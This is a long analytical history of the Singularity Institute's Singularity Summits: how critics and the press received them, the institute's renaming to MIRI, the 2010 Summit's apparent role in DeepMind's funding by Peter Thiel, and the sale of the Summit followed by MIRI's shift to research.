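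- Ronald Bailey explained that the institute existed to solve the "urgent problem" of making very smart AIs friendly, since they might otherwise find a better use for our matter.
- David Orban of the website Singularity Hub, who called the event a resounding success, reported that Yudkowsky had shown the unacceptable results of handling AI badly.
- Glenn Derene of *Popular Mechanics* promised to unplug any computer that started refining its own intelligence at an accelerating rate, and "take a baseball bat to it".

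Derene's plan would not have impressed Salamon, who thought nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had started. But Derene had not concluded that AI should arrive sooner. Four reporters came away with the warning and one blogger came away enthusiastic, which is some evidence that the message got through, though all of them wrote about technology and probably paid more attention than most of the audience.

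The institute could have found out what the other attendees thought. In 2009 the host asked attendees to fill in a questionnaire, which asked how they had heard about the event. Adding a question about whether they now wanted AI development to go faster or slower would have been easy. The institute doesn't seem to have published the answers it did collect.

### Did the institute lose credibility by association?

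Objections to the Summit are different from objections to the idea of AI risk. The institute could have answered complaints about celebrity speakers by running a more serious conference or none, but cancelling the Summit would not have persuaded critics who thought superhuman AI was a fantasy. Many critics had both complaints and did not separate them.

Schulman's comments are the best example of criticism of the event. After the first day in 2009, he wrote for The New Atlantis that many speakers had just added a few remarks about the singularity to talks they gave elsewhere. He thought Chalmers was by far the best speaker because he went straight to whether the singularity would happen at all. alfin2100's sympathetic blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) quotes Schulman's verdict on the whole weekend, that the proceedings "rang of celebrity worship". On the first day, Kurzweil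 came on stage with a pad of paper and offered his thoughts on the other speakers. On the second, he recited answers to his critics, mostly from his book. The closing panel was about personalities instead of ideas.

Schulman concluded that the Summit had borrowed the form of an academic conference for something that was neither a science nor an academic discipline: "It is a movement." He meant this partly as advice, since attendees had told him they wanted more discussion. Al Fin, the blogger who quoted him, went further and suggested that the organisers learn from political rallies and religious revivals. Such suggestions help explain why outsiders kept making religious comparisons. When a reader of Schulman's blog compared the singularity to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven, Schulman mostly agreed, but added that transhumanists intended to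 bring it about themselves.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, made the religious comparison famous. In August 2010, a few days before that year's Summit, he published "The First Church of Robotics" in *The New York Times*. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010), a blog post from the same day, quotes his argument that engineers fear death like everyone else and look to technology for an answer. He wanted people to think of computers as "inert, passive tools". According to The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, he concluded that "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture" was taking shape and that engineers should keep religious ideas out of their work.

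Lanier's example of this religion was Singularity University, not the Singularity Institute. But a year later, Vassar himself linked the institute to the movement Lanier had criticized. In his letter introducing the institute's strategic plan, he said Lanier had been writing about "the growing Singularity movement", and quoted Lanier's remark that its ideas were "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many influential technologists. Vassar presented this complaint as proof of influence and omitted what Lanier had said about religion.

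Lanier's criticism was an odd thing to show donors. A charity that wanted to keep its distance from Kurzweil's optimism would have pointed out that Lanier was criticising somebody else. The letter suggests that the institute still saw the wider movement as an asset in 2011. However, the Summit probably had little to do with Lanier's objection. Anyone who sees computers as passive tools will reject the warning that an AI might pursue its own goals, regardless of who delivers it or what else is on the programme.

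Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who blogs as mathbabe, made a more confused attack in *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013). Google had just hired Kurzweil, and O'Neil worried that believers in the singularity were "infiltrating" a powerful company. She treated Kurzweil, the institute, Vinge and LessWrong as parts of one ideology. She also cited a 2010 newspaper article about the institute's "opening" and its close ties to Google's founders, but the institute had opened ten years earlier, so she had most likely mixed it up with Singularity University.

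O'Neil used the Summit as evidence. She quoted a passage from Vinge's 1993 essay about people who stay behind after the singularity and enjoy the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". She noted that Vinge and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had spoken at the latest Summit, and asked what these people were planning for everyone else. A reader named Patrick, who knew some of the people involved, replied that Kurzweil, Muehlhauser and Vinge would each refuse to endorse the others' quotations in her article. Kurzweil thought the singularity was inevitable and good, Muehlhauser thought it could be a disaster, and Vinge thought nobody could predict its consequences, so there was no point in trying to steer it.

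O'Neil's article is the best example of the Summit hurting the institute by association, because she treated speaking at the same conference as a sign of shared beliefs. But Kurzweil's new job prompted the article, and she was just as bothered by an essay that had nothing to do with the conference. In it, Muehlhauser urged people to save the world by donating to organisations like his, which she found elitist.

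Kurzweil's formal tie to the institute was looser than it looked. The institute counted him as a board member for several years up to 2010. Muehlhauser wrote in a comment on Joshua Fox's history that, as far as he could tell from the minutes, Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and for most of that time Kurzweil hadn't known he was on the board. Few outsiders could have guessed this, because they saw his name on the board and at the top of the programme.

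Recent critics have centred their case on the connection between optimists and pessimists. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, belief in the singularity, LessWrong's rationalism and several related movements into one family, which they trace to eugenics. They argue that people who want to build superhuman AI and people who warn about it have the same utopian hopes. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker attacked both Kurzweil's forecasts and Yudkowsky's fears, along with plans to colonise space.

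The Summit programmes support part of this argument. The same event hosted talks on living much longer, copying human brains into computers and stopping AI from killing everyone, and Yudkowsky shared a panel with Thiel and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. It is fair to say that the people warning about AI and the people excited by it knew each other well. Those ties are little evidence of whether the warning is correct. Gebru, Torres and Becker also reject much of the case for AI risk on other grounds, and they would have found plenty to criticise in the institute's writings without any Summits.

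*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a critique in The New Atlantis, also has little to do with the conference. It objects to giving machines a set of moral rules, because philosophers have argued for centuries about which rules are right. It describes Friendly AI researchers as "only dimly aware" of this history. It does connect the project with the transhumanist hope of perfecting human bodies, but changing the speakers would not have settled which morality to use.

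Published criticism may understate the damage, because academics who quietly decided that the institute wasn't worth their time would have left no record of it. A 2009 blog post by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and a friend of Vassar, hints at how the Summit looked to his profession. He offered his readers half-price tickets, but he expected them to find the event funny and joked that the agenda would include turning all matter in the universe into conscious computers.

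Karnofsky distinguished AI risk from the institute more clearly than most people did, taking the risk seriously while doubting the organisation. Watching Kurzweil and Thiel at Summits added to his doubts. Because some donors followed his advice, those added doubts may have hurt the institute more than any mockery did.

### What the institute gained by sharing a stage with optimists

Reinhart made the best argument for mixing the warning with other futurism, using Yudkowsky's idea of future shock levels, which rank ideas about the future by how strange they seem. People one level below an idea tend to be enthusiastic about it. People two levels below react strongly, with either excitement or disbelief, and people three levels below are frightened. An idea four levels above its audience "can get you burned at the stake".

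Reinhart argued in *SIAI* that the Summit moved the public up these levels. Someone who had already read a friendly article about robots and longer lives would be less shocked to hear about an intelligence explosion. Experts would then fear ridicule less, and a few people would move from vague thoughts about the distant future to practical work. An optimist like Kurzweil helps here because he makes the idea of superhuman machines familiar and lets somebody else explain the danger.

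The argument is sensible, but it depends on the coverage being friendly and on familiarity with one idea carrying over to the next. Reinhart counted *Popular Mechanics* among the successes, probably meaning the article in which Derene described a "techno-futurist rapture" and reached for the baseball bat. Even favourable coverage could make the wrong idea familiar. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a Forbes article about that year's Summit, describes the singularity as the moment when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" human intelligence. A reader who learned it that way might find Kurzweil less strange and still see no reason to worry.

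The size of the audience is a stronger point in the Summit's favour. Stuart Fox wrote that Kurzweil was the man everyone had come to see, and Schulman heard attendees asking each other, "Have you seen Ray?" If 800 people each heard all three AI risk talks in 2009, the institute delivered its warning 2,400 times in one weekend. A specialist conference with 28 talks on AI risk would have needed about 86 people to match that, and most of them would have agreed with the institute before they arrived. The Summit's real total was lower, since Khan noticed many people lounging around the coffee room and said he went mostly to socialise.

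The summits drew some people the institute badly needed to reach. The 2012 audience included engineers from Google and IBM, hedge fund analysts and defence contractors who were building AI, according to a magazine-style report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The audience was also less gullible than the religious comparisons suggest. In 2009 Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee argued that AI with broad, human-like abilities might be only about ten years away, then asked for a show of hands. Khan reported that most of the audience disagreed.

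Joshua Fox thought famous speakers gave the institute a "tacit endorsement" of its seriousness, if not its views. That helped an unknown charity with a strange message, but it was less persuasive to people who looked closely, as Karnofsky did, and the choice of speakers annoyed some supporters. A donor called Larks commented under Fox's post that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute. Larks was delighted that the institute had given up the Summit and expected to donate more than if it had kept the event.

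### Why the institute changed its name

By 2012 the word "singularity" was as much of a problem for the institute as any speaker. When Singularity University (2012) announced that it was buying the Summit, Muehlhauser said the word's meaning had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute began to study self-improving AI. He said the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations.

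He was right about the word. Readers commenting on O'Neil's article applied it to particle physics, high-frequency stock trading and the folk-rock musicians of Laurel Canyon. One exasperated reader insisted that it had a precise meaning to do with self-improving machines, and another corrected that meaning. Before the correction, the first reader had found a July 2007 blog post by Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, who complained in the heading that the word had lost all meaning. Anissimov had therefore noticed the problem before the second Summit, and the institute kept using the word for five more years.

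Singularity University made matters worse after its founding in 2008. It and the Singularity Institute were both in the Bay Area, had connections with Kurzweil, and used the unusual word "singularity". According to Joshua Fox, Yudkowsky called what the university did "technoyay". Fox thought it taught people about exciting new devices and had little to do with the singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense. Muehlhauser disagreed, replying that Kurzweil used the word for accelerating technological change, which the university did try to help people contribute to.

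The institute had added to the confusion. Its full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was clumsy, and in the name's last few years the institute usually shortened it to "Singularity Institute", dropping the words that set it apart from the university. It also acquired the singularity.org web address shortly before giving up the name. One of Fox's readers had followed the institute for years and still found the differences confusing.

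Muehlhauser's explanation leaves out that Singularity University was buying the institute's brand along with the Summit, so the institute needed a new name whether or not the old one confused people. But the confusion probably made the old name easier to give up. The name was worth more to an organisation that taught accelerating change than to one that kept having to explain that it meant something else by "singularity".

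The new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dropped "singularity" and avoided "artificial intelligence". Fox liked both changes. He had worked at a software company where nobody would use the phrase "artificial intelligence", even though one of the founders had a doctorate in computer science, because the field had failed to deliver on its promises and lost its funding around 1990. "Machine intelligence" meant much the same but was less associated with that failure. This was Fox's explanation, and the institute may have had other reasons.

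Fox's one complaint was that the name could belong to any group doing AI research. Nothing in it suggests danger or safety. Someone who came across MIRI in 2013 was unlikely to mistake it for Singularity University, but could easily have assumed it was trying to build intelligent machines as fast as possible.

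## Did the Summits help to launch DeepMind and speed up AI?

The 2010 Summit probably helped to launch DeepMind, a London company that set out to build AGI. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis used the event to reach Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Whether this sped up AI depends on how much longer Hassabis would have taken to find the money elsewhere, and two years is a reasonable upper guess.

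This episode could affect the verdict on the Summits more than anything in the institute's accounts. Thiel's first investment in DeepMind, $2 million or a little more, was about three times the Summit's total income from 2010 to 2012, and eight or nine times what he gave the institute in the same year as the investment. The Summit may therefore have raised more money for DeepMind, which was building AI, than for the institute, which feared unsafe AI.

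### How Hassabis reached Thiel

Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 12 or 13, and wrote a best-selling computer game at about 16. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), told the story of its funding at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch. He placed the Summit "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo", and said Hassabis went to San Francisco for it because he had heard that California had real venture capitalists.

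Hassabis met Thiel there and talked about chess instead of his company. Thiel, a strong player, found him interesting and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company.

*The New York Times* placed the chess conversation at a party at Thiel's home instead, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). In this account, Hassabis brought up chess, and Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the following day. Hassabis said that the bishop and the knight have the same nominal value, but the best players understand what each does well. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the *Times*.

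The two versions are easy to reconcile if the party was for Summit attendees. Mallaby may have merged the conference and the party when telling the story aloud. Business Insider doesn't mention the Summit, so someone who read only that article wouldn't know that the institute had any connection to DeepMind. But Hassabis spoke at the Summit that year, which probably explains why he was in San Francisco.

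The reported amounts also differ slightly. The newspaper gave about $2.25 million, while Mallaby told the podcast host Tim Ferriss that $2 million bought half the company at a valuation of $4 million. Hassabis recalled in a 2017 talk that Thiel decided to invest during the first meeting, although he had never invested outside the United States and needed convincing that a technology company could succeed in London.

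Hassabis had picked out Thiel as an investor and went to the Summit because Thiel would be there. His year of preparation suggests that he did not go to learn about the singularity. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had been determined to build superintelligence since he was about 17. The Summit therefore gave him access to Thiel, but not the idea for the company.

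Reinhart had listed meetings between attendees, some of them rich, as a benefit of the Summit, and this was one such meeting. The institute could choose the speakers, but it had no say in what they and the investors agreed afterwards.

### What part did Yudkowsky play?

Some longtime followers of the institute credit Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. In a February 2023 post quoted by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had "helped deepmind get funded". Mallaby, speaking at the book launch, and Business Insider both told the story without mentioning Yudkowsky.

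Altman is a weak witness to what happened in 2010. Smoking Robot also reports that Yudkowsky had said two months earlier that he and Altman had never met, as far as he could remember. The newsletter treats the post as a reply to Yudkowsky's criticism of AI developers, so Altman had a motive to exaggerate. He could have heard the story from Elon Musk, who knew both Hassabis and Thiel. His wording is also vague, since Yudkowsky could have "helped" by making an introduction or just by making AGI seem less absurd to investors.

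Yudkowsky may well have introduced the founders to Thiel before Hassabis brought up chess. If so, some of the responsibility shifts from the conference to Yudkowsky's connection with Thiel, which was older than the Summits. He could have made the same introduction by email in a year without a Summit.

Yudkowsky may have influenced Legg even earlier. Legg reportedly first came across the idea of AGI at a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted to speed up AI. If that is true, both the institute's early enthusiasm and its later warnings contributed to DeepMind, and the Summit played no part in the early influence.

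Yudkowsky apparently hasn't publicly explained why he would have made such an introduction. It may not have looked like a mistake at the time, since the institute itself hoped that somebody careful would build a safe AI first. Some followers remember him admitting that his work helped create both DeepMind and OpenAI and made the situation much worse by his own standards. At least one remembers this only vaguely, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks about the 2010 meeting. His view that the founding of OpenAI was a catastrophe is better known.

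### From Thiel's money to Google and OpenAI

Thiel invested through his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. His partner Luke Nosek, also a backer of the institute, went to London for DeepMind's board meetings and came back enthusiastic. The other partners were more sceptical and, as the sums grew, asked what the product would be. Hassabis thought the question missed the point, because AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete.

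Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund decided at the last minute not to lead DeepMind's third funding round, though it still put in some money. According to *Book review*, however, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Both accounts could be true if his partners kept investing after he lost interest.

Jaan Tallinn's money helped to keep DeepMind going, but he had no part in launching it, although people sometimes name him alongside Thiel as an initial funder. Tallinn has clarified that he did not take part in the first funding round and that his investment fund joined only the second and third, ending up with about 1% of the company.

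Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, or $658 million. If Tallinn's fund still held 1%, its share came to about $6.6 million, more than nine times what MIRI spent in 2013. Some of the profit may have funded his later donations to reduce existential risk, but nobody seems to have traced it.

Hassabis was not eager to join Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising, and Google could supply the computing power he needed. Facebook made a higher offer, but Hassabis lost interest after testing Mark Zuckerberg over dinner. When he brought up other technologies, Zuckerberg was just as excited about 3D printing as about AI. Mallaby estimated that Google spent nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research over the next decade. Thiel's first $2 million is tiny by comparison, but without early investors there might have been no company for Google to buy.

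The connection to OpenAI also starts with Thiel. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Hassabis met Musk because Thiel had funded them both. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk there. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

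Musk tried to buy DeepMind and failed. In 2015 he and Altman founded OpenAI as a rival to Google, and promised to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. Earlier, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. According to a passage of Mallaby's book quoted in *Book review*, they used what they heard there "to double-cross" Hassabis. If that is fair, DeepMind's own safety meeting helped OpenAI get started.

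It is harder to connect the Summit to OpenAI than to DeepMind. Altman brought Musk the idea, and Musk already wanted to be the leading industrialist of the century. The two might have founded a rival to Google even if Google had built its AI laboratory without DeepMind. Later events, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022, depended on so many other people's decisions that it makes little sense to trace them to a conversation about chess.

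### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

Mallaby thinks Thiel was essential. At the Council on Foreign Relations event he said there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up whose first product was more than a decade away. Thiel's terms partly support this. Hassabis gave up half the company for what Mallaby called "a derisively small amount", which suggests he had no better offer.

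Although Hassabis had no plan B in August 2010, he might still have found a way to raise money later. He had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and without the Summit he would probably have looked for another way to reach him, such as a mutual acquaintance or a different conference. Thiel would still have liked chess and unpopular ideas. But the Summit also offered a setting where an AGI company did not sound ridiculous, which would have been harder to replace than the introduction.

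DeepMind had other possible sources of money. Tallinn was already giving to the institute by December 2010 and later invested in DeepMind, though he might not have wanted to lead a first round, particularly in a company building the technology he feared. Musk also invested in DeepMind before the sale. Hassabis had earned a lot from computer games as a teenager and could perhaps have paid for a few months of work himself.

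Thiel's complaint that DeepMind had become too mainstream by late 2012 is the best clue to how long any delay would have lasted. The LessWrong reviewer thought the complaint sounded bizarre for 2012, but if AI had become even somewhat more fashionable by then, Hassabis could probably have found another investor within about two years. The delay might have been only a few months if he had reached Thiel another way. It could also have been fatal to DeepMind if Legg or Suleyman had taken other work in the meantime.

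If DeepMind had started later, the whole field would not have been delayed by the same amount. But in 2016 one of its programs beat a champion at the board game Go, which many researchers had not expected for another decade. This suggests DeepMind brought at least some results forward. Its protein-folding system, AlphaFold, followed in 2020 and led to a Nobel Prize.

The chatbots that later set off the race owed less to DeepMind. *Book review* notes that DeepMind underestimated the benefits of building ever larger models around 2019 and fell behind OpenAI for a while. A weaker DeepMind might therefore have delayed progress on Go and proteins by years but had little direct effect on ChatGPT. If the 2010 Summit sped up AI a great deal, it probably did so by provoking the founding of OpenAI, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it helped DeepMind get funding.

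How much this matters also depends on whether the race would have happened anyway. Mallaby leans towards thinking so. The reviewer is unconvinced and blames Altman and Musk for starting it for reasons that had little to do with competition from China. If Mallaby is right, the Summit mainly affected who took part and how early. If the reviewer is right, a few personal relationships mattered a great deal, including one that Thiel's investment led to.

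### Did the warnings themselves speed up AI?

Some critics accuse the institute more broadly of encouraging some people to build superhuman AI by telling them it would be the most important invention in history. It is hard to warn that a technology could kill everyone without also advertising how powerful it would be. Altman's 2023 post supports the accusation, since he wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI".

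Longtime followers were still arguing in 2025 about whether the institute's strategy had been a mistake. Some think its plan to build a Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew at the time. They argue that a small team working fast and in secret could easily miss a fatal flaw, and that the rest of the world had no reason to trust it with so much power. One critic had argued since 2004 that the institute should put more effort into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI, and look into making people more intelligent instead.

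The plan itself probably did little to speed up AI. Hassabis had little reason to see the institute as a serious competitor, so he is unlikely to have founded DeepMind to beat it. DeepMind also took a very different technical approach. The institute's publicity is more likely to have done so. Even someone who broadly defended the institute thought there was a strong case that raising the profile of superintelligence had brought it closer. That defender also pointed out that the publicity had helped to build the field of alignment, and that people should generally hear about a threat to their lives.

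A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, put the defence more bluntly, arguing that market forces will produce AGI sooner or later. In the commenter's view, the choice was therefore whether AGI would arrive with or without a warning, even if the warning made it arrive faster.

This defence relies on the phrase "sooner or later", but the timing could matter. If researchers need decades to learn how to make AI safe, losing a few years could be worse than having fewer people worried. The institute also had a third option, which was to publish its warnings, run LessWrong and train researchers without holding a yearly event where founders of AI companies could meet investors.

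That makes the Summit harder to defend than the institute's outreach as a whole. The Summit recruited few of the early alignment researchers, and the best-documented business deal to come out of any Summit funded a company building AGI. People who say the outreach was justified because it created the alignment field are mostly describing the benefits of LessWrong and the Visiting Fellows programme.

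### Was it better to have DeepMind in the lead?

The Summit's best defence may be that DeepMind's founders took the danger of AI seriously. Legg had written about it on his blog and discussed it in an interview when few AI researchers would do so in public. Hassabis hoped to gather the best scientists in one secluded place, somewhat like the Manhattan Project, and have them develop superintelligence carefully without competitors. If somebody was going to build AGI, someone worried about the risks might prefer that these people did it. Some of the institute's followers had expected AGI to come from a financial firm or a technology giant with no interest in safety, and they consider DeepMind's leading role a clear improvement.

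DeepMind also did safety research. In 2017 Legg and some of his colleagues worked with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, on a method for training AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers later used this method to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. But more helpful chatbots also attracted more customers and investment, so even this safety research may have sped up the race to build AI.

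The founders had less control than they had hoped. They sold the company within four years, and OpenAI's founding ended any chance of a single careful project. Suleyman pushed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, but the LessWrong reviewer thought he lacked the political skill to get his way. By June 2026 Hassabis was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted "smart regulation", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). That August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that he was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind.

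Yudkowsky had a fairly generous opinion of the founders. He credited Hassabis with understanding more of the problem than many others, though he thought he and Hassabis still disagreed about important parts of it. He rated Legg even higher but did not think Legg was in charge.

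## Why did the institute sell the Summits, and what happened afterwards?

The institute sold the Summits because Singularity University asked to buy them when the institute already wanted to do more research. Without an offer, it would have kept running them. MIRI raised more money and published more research over the next two years, but so much else changed that the sale was only part of the reason. The Summit became a series of events for business executives and seems to have stopped covering AI risk.

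### How the deal came about

MIRI told its supporters after the sale that Singularity University had approached the institute in late 2011. A few months before that approach, the institute had been planning to expand the Summit. It did not agree to negotiate until mid-2012. Muehlhauser, writing around the start of 2014 in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, dates the decision to cut back on outreach to the same time. That decision was conditional on the sale going through.

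The last Summit took place in October 2012 at San Francisco's Masonic Center. Muehlhauser was delighted with it, but in MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) he called the event "a tremendous amount of work each year" and joked about catching up on several weeks of lost sleep. Vassar had already left, and Muehlhauser, the executive director, was working long hours on the event, so any estimate of staff time that counts only Willey and Vassar is too low for 2012.

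In November, before the sale closed, four people spent a week at the Singularity Institute's Berkeley office working on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. The institute held the workshop mainly to find out how large a research team should be and whether anyone could make progress on it. The participants thought they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers. So the institute had a promising new use for its time by 6 December, when Singularity University announced the purchase.

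Under the agreement, the institute would remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years". A year later, Muehlhauser still expected this, and thought co-producing would take very little effort. But the date of the next Summit was up to Singularity University, which had not set one.

### Was the mission accomplished?

In its winter fundraising appeal, the institute gave supporters a more flattering reason for the change. MIRI said it had spent 12 years on movement-building, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and could now say "Mission Accomplished", or at least "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It also said its community had grown large enough that many qualified researchers were available, if it could afford to hire them.

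The events of 2013 do not fit this claim very well. When the sale was announced, Muehlhauser said the institute was looking for mathematicians and computer scientists. Four months later, MIRI (2013) wrote in its new strategy that it might or might not hire researchers. It preferred to run small workshops, at about $5,000 each, until it knew more about how to produce this kind of research.

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Neither of the two researchers it had hired in 2012 was still on the full-time staff. Money can't have been the main obstacle to having more researchers, because donations had risen sharply and most of the proceeds from the Summit were still in a fund for researchers. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation had begun 2014 with "very few people available to do the work".

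The claim had some basis, though. MIRI hired two researchers in April 2014, one of whom, Benja Fallenstein, was already an unpaid or part-time associate when the institute sold the Summit. According to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 227 people sent serious applications for its workshops between June and December 2013. MIRI considered 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year.

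MIRI had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23. Some of them may have watched a Summit talk or read LessWrong without getting in touch, so movement-building could still have helped. But MIRI found them by asking for applications, which it could have done years earlier.

The timing suggests that "Mission Accomplished" was mostly a justification for accepting the deal. If the institute had concluded that it no longer needed the Summit, it would have had reason to stop even without a buyer, but Muehlhauser wrote that it would have carried on. MIRI also did most of its planning after the sale, spending dozens of hours on strategy between January and March 2013 and consulting more than 20 outside advisers.

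The institute did want to do more research, and had wanted to long before the sale. The 2011 plan ranked research first among its priorities and the Summit last, and MIRI told supporters in April 2013 that becoming a research institute had been its goal for about a decade. Since the Summit was its lowest priority, the institute didn't need much reason to accept an offer for it. The sale was sensible, but the slogan made it sound as if the institute had sold the Summit because its work there was finished.

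### What MIRI learned about outreach

Muehlhauser's outreach review is the closest thing to the institute's own evaluation of the Summit, although it mainly covers 2013, when there was no Summit. He divides outreach into direct and indirect. Direct outreach tells people about MIRI's mission, which by then he called the "superintelligence control problem". Indirect outreach introduces them to ideas that make the mission easier to understand later, such as careful reasoning, global catastrophes, or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good.

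He thought indirect outreach worked better because of "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion of an argument. Someone who has never considered that an AI could be very intelligent and still have harmful goals has to accept several new ideas before Friendly AI research seems worthwhile, and few people will do that during one talk.

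The evidence for direct outreach in 2013 was discouraging:

- Staff gave talks at Stanford, Oxford, three technology companies and the Effective Altruism Summit. By Muehlhauser's recollection, these reached about 195 people in all, a quarter of a typical Summit audience. Only the effective altruism talks led to donations that MIRI knew of.
- About 65 people came to a party for MIRI's new name and 75 to a book launch. Most were close friends of the organisation, and the journalists MIRI had invited produced no major stories.
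- Conversations about AI risk at networking events seemed to have "produced negligible value", even after staff tried several ways of presenting it.

Muehlhauser's best evidence for indirect outreach was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. When he saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had become involved. The story was the most common first contact, followed by Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. MIRI had also given away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters, and Muehlhauser guessed from web traffic that 100 to 400 readers a month went on to the rest of the story because of them.

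These are informal observations, and Muehlhauser doesn't say how many people he asked. Tracing people back to their first contact with the institute also ignores the influence of later contacts. Someone who enjoyed the Harry Potter story in 2010 and decided to donate after the 2011 Summit would be attributed to the story. Still, the method would have counted people who first encountered the institute at a Summit, and there were evidently fewer of them than people who first encountered it through the fan fiction.

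A survey of donors supports this. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first found it, and about 35 people answered. Yudkowsky's blog posts had brought in 21 of them and the Harry Potter story four, according to the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). The Summit and all other sources combined accounted for the remaining ten or so. An anonymous donor quoted in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) described the decision to give as "heavily dependent" on MIRI's relationship with LessWrong.

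The survey probably undercounts the Summit somewhat, because MIRI did it after the sale, when donors who had liked the conference and had no interest in mathematics might already have stopped giving. But in the same review, Muehlhauser also mentions that some supporters had bought tickets instead of donating, or had donated less because they had already paid for a ticket. The Summit's accounts would not show these lost donations.

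Muehlhauser's most damaging point is that the institute, in its early years, appealed directly to people who were interested in future technology but did not necessarily reason well. When Yudkowsky gave them basic arguments about AI, he wrote, their replies resembled free association. Readers who came to improve their reasoning were more likely to do something useful once they heard the case for AI risk.

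The Summit selected people in exactly the way he regretted, though he was not writing about it specifically. It was also a poor example of either direct or indirect outreach. Muehlhauser treats it as direct, but few of its later talks were about AI risk, and only a handful, such as Julia Galef's 2012 talk on rationality, would count as indirect.

### Leaving the public to others

MIRI's April 2013 strategy is more favorable to the Summit. In it, MIRI credited public outreach, particularly the Summit, with having "brought our mission to thousands of people" and greatly enlarged the institute's networks. MIRI gave two reasons for doing less outreach. More of it might not add much to what MIRI had already done, and two university groups could do it better: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had just received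 a burst of press coverage.

Neither reason implies that the Summit had been a mistake. In 2006 there was no Cambridge centre to leave the work to. But the argument about prestige counts against the claim that famous speakers had given the institute legitimacy, because after seven Summits MIRI still thought it could not match the prestige of a Cambridge centre that had barely opened.

By mid-2014, Muehlhauser was more confident. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he proposed leaving most public outreach to the two university groups, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. He wrote that their efforts had gone well and that AI researchers were starting to ask what technical work they or their students could do, and he saw it as MIRI's job to have an answer ready. He concluded that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new strategy.

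That claim was too strong. MIRI had shown that it could produce technical papers when it focused on them, and that other people could draw attention to AI risk. It had not yet shown that the papers would make AI safer, or that researchers outside its circle would find them useful.

The division of labour did work for publicity. In 2014 MIRI did less outreach than the year before, while public interest in AI risk grew enormously. Muehlhauser attributed most of this growth to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and the Cambridge and Future of Life groups. The website Edge.org then asked many scientists and writers about the long-term risks of AI for its 2015 annual question.

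Muehlhauser named seven people whose answers broadly agreed with MIRI. Five of them had spoken at Summits: Bostrom, Omohundro, Tallinn, Tegmark and Yudkowsky. This is little evidence of a delayed success for the conference, because at least four of the five had worked on or worried about AI risk before they appeared there. Tegmark is the only one the Summit might have persuaded.

### Did MIRI do better without the Summit?

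On most measures, MIRI did better in the two years after the sale than in 2012. In the table below, the donation figures for 2012 and 2013 each cover the 12 months from March, and the 2012 figure is inferred from MIRI's estimate that funding grew by about 75% in 2013.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | About $0.9 million | About $1.6 million | $1.24 million |
| Research workshops | 1 | 5 | 1 |
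| Research output | 11 publications of all kinds | 10 technical papers and reports | 14 technical papers and reports |
| Full-time researchers at year end | Unclear | 1 | 3 |

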